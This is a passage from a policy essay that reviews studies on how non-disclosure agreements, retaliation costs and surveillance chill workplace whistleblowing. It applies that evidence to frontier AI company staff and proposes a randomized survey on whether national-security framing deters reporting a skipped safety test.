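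These results may be better evidence of a chilling effect than the Glassdoor reviews. Workers already had the right to report hazards to OSHA, and GAO notes that the Labor Department, which includes OSHA, considers contract terms that bar such reports "not enforceable". If the new laws produced more of these reports, some workers had probably been keeping quiet about hazards they were already free to report. But the three state laws that Sockin and colleagues studied also banned retaliation against people who spoke up, so the extra complaints may come from stronger protection as well as from less restrictive contracts.

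*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compared firms in states that weakened NDAs about misconduct with firms elsewhere. The first group received more news coverage afterwards, especially about legal issues and social responsibility, and the articles became more negative. The increase was concentrated among firms with many employees and high media visibility. The study counts articles rather than sources, so some of the increase may have come from journalists taking more interest in misconduct rather than from more employees speaking up.

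*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that safety and other working conditions improved after states limited NDAs, and that companies filled vacancies faster. This suggests that the increase in complaints does not mean that workplaces had become worse. Employers may have fixed problems they could no longer hide.

However, *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, by Chen, Ma and Zhang, used LinkedIn data on more than 50,000 venture-backed American start-ups and found that the reforms reduced the hiring of women by about 8%. The drop was concentrated among junior women and in small or male-dominated firms. Some employers may have avoided hiring people they thought were more likely to have something to report. An AI company might similarly become reluctant to hire outspoken safety researchers if the law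 made it easier for those researchers to disclose what they found.

All of these studies use state reforms from roughly the same period, and the states probably overlap. If something else about those states encouraged people to speak up, it could have biased the results of several studies.

### Beliefs, lost income and surveillance

In an experiment on noncompetes, Prescott and Starr told some workers whether the law would enforce their agreement. The information changed what workers believed and what they said they would do, but some still took an unenforceable agreement into account when they considered a new job. A company that tells its staff plainly what they may report might therefore get more reports, but probably wouldn't remove the whole effect of a frightening contract. The experiment measured stated intentions to change jobs, which may be a poor guide to whether someone would report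 a danger.

In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied whether workers report more when losing their jobs would cost them less. American states raise unemployment benefits at different times, usually for reasons unrelated to safety at any particular workplace. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly without changing what a worker knows or has signed. The study found that workers made more safety complaints to OSHA when benefits rose. The main risk is that states may raise benefits when their economies are changing in other ways that also affect complaints.

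Surveillance can also affect lawful behaviour. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when the press began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Traffic fell, although reading the articles was legal. Some readers may simply have lost interest in the subject, and looking something up is a much smaller step than reporting an employer.

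AI employees have more specific reasons to feel watched. AIWI lists a press report from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal communications and identify employees who had seen the leaked information. An employee who knows about such a tool might avoid mentioning a skipped test even in a message to a colleague who is allowed to discuss it. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens.

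### How far the results carry over to AI companies

Frontier AI staff differ from most workers in these studies. An experienced researcher can probably find another well-paid job, so unemployment benefits matter little to her. She may also have unusually strong reasons to speak. Someone who thinks a model could kill millions will accept a larger personal loss than someone reporting a routine safety hazard. Kokotajlo risked equity worth 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. If many of his colleagues felt as he did, the studies would overstate how much contracts silence AI staff.

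The effect could also be larger in AI. An employee who forfeits $2 million in equity, as in the earlier expected-loss example, loses far more than most workers do when they lose a job. Only a few companies build frontier models, so blacklisting could shut a researcher out of the work she most wants to do. Strong views can also lead employees to stay silent, because someone who believes that secrecy gives developers time to make models safe may think that a leak would lead to deaths.

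AI staff may also find it harder to stay anonymous. The increase in news that Holstead and colleagues found was concentrated at large firms, perhaps partly because sources there are harder to identify. Google and Meta are large, but compartmentalisation removes much of that protection.

Sockin and colleagues found that current employees and recent hires were less likely to speak out when NDAs covered them. Fast-growing AI companies have many recent hires. Information and professional services, the industries most like AI, were also among those with the most NDAs, so the study includes some workers at least somewhat similar to AI engineers.

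But the reform that these economists studied already covers many AI employees. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, which limited NDAs in 2019, yet OpenAI still made departing staff sign its exit papers years later. The 2019 law concerned unlawful acts in the workplace. An engineer who wants to describe a dangerous but lawful model would need a different reform, and nobody has measured what effect that would have.

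The direction of these results is therefore a better guide than their size. Looser contracts and a smaller loss from dismissal would probably lead some AI employees to say more, but the 6% and 24% figures are not reliable predictions of how much more.

### An experiment on the China argument

No published study appears to separate the effect of a national-security reason for secrecy from the effect of ordinary confidentiality. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) examined whether the agency's policies, forms and agreements include the whistleblower provisions the law requires, but an audit of wording can't show whether anyone stays silent. Comparing intelligence staff with commercial engineers wouldn't separate the two effects either, because different laws apply to the two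 groups.

When OpenAI changed its policy in January 2026, it cited national security as a reason for secrecy and also rewrote its reporting rules. A change in the number of reports could come from either, which makes the policy change hard to use as a natural experiment.

In the test proposed earlier, some employees read that a confidentiality rule protects secrets from competitors, and others read that it protects them from China. Researchers could isolate the effect by assigning people to the groups at random. A third group should read no reason, to show whether either reason matters. Everyone would read the same account of a skipped safety test and the same statement of what the law allows. Each person would then say how likely they would be to tell each of the following: a manager, California's attorney general, a congressional committee in closed session, an outside evaluator and a newspaper.

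The researchers should also ask what punishment each participant expects and how much she thinks her report would help China. The answers would help them interpret the results, as the table shows.

| How the China group differs from the competitor group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Less willing to tell a newspaper, but as willing to tell the committee | They worry that China will read the story |
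| Less willing to tell anyone outside, and expecting harsher punishment | They fear prosecution or dismissal |
| More willing to tell the committee or the attorney general | They think a national-security problem is the government's business |
| No clear difference | The China argument adds little in this situation, or the survey was too small |

The survey would need about 385 people in each group, or 1,155 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share willing to report, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 1,560 in each group, or 4,680 in all, to detect a fall from 50% to 45%. More than 1,000 AI employees backed "Pacing the Frontier", so the smaller survey might just be possible within the industry. But it should also recruit people who didn't sign, since signatories may be more willing than their colleagues to speak up. A larger version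 could include engineers from other technology companies, though they may care less than frontier AI staff about a race with China.

People don't always do what they say they would do in a survey, so the researchers could finish by offering every participant a link to real advice on reporting a danger. They could count how many people in each group open it, without recording who they are. Opening a link is much easier than reporting an employer, but the count would show whether the China argument changes anything people do.
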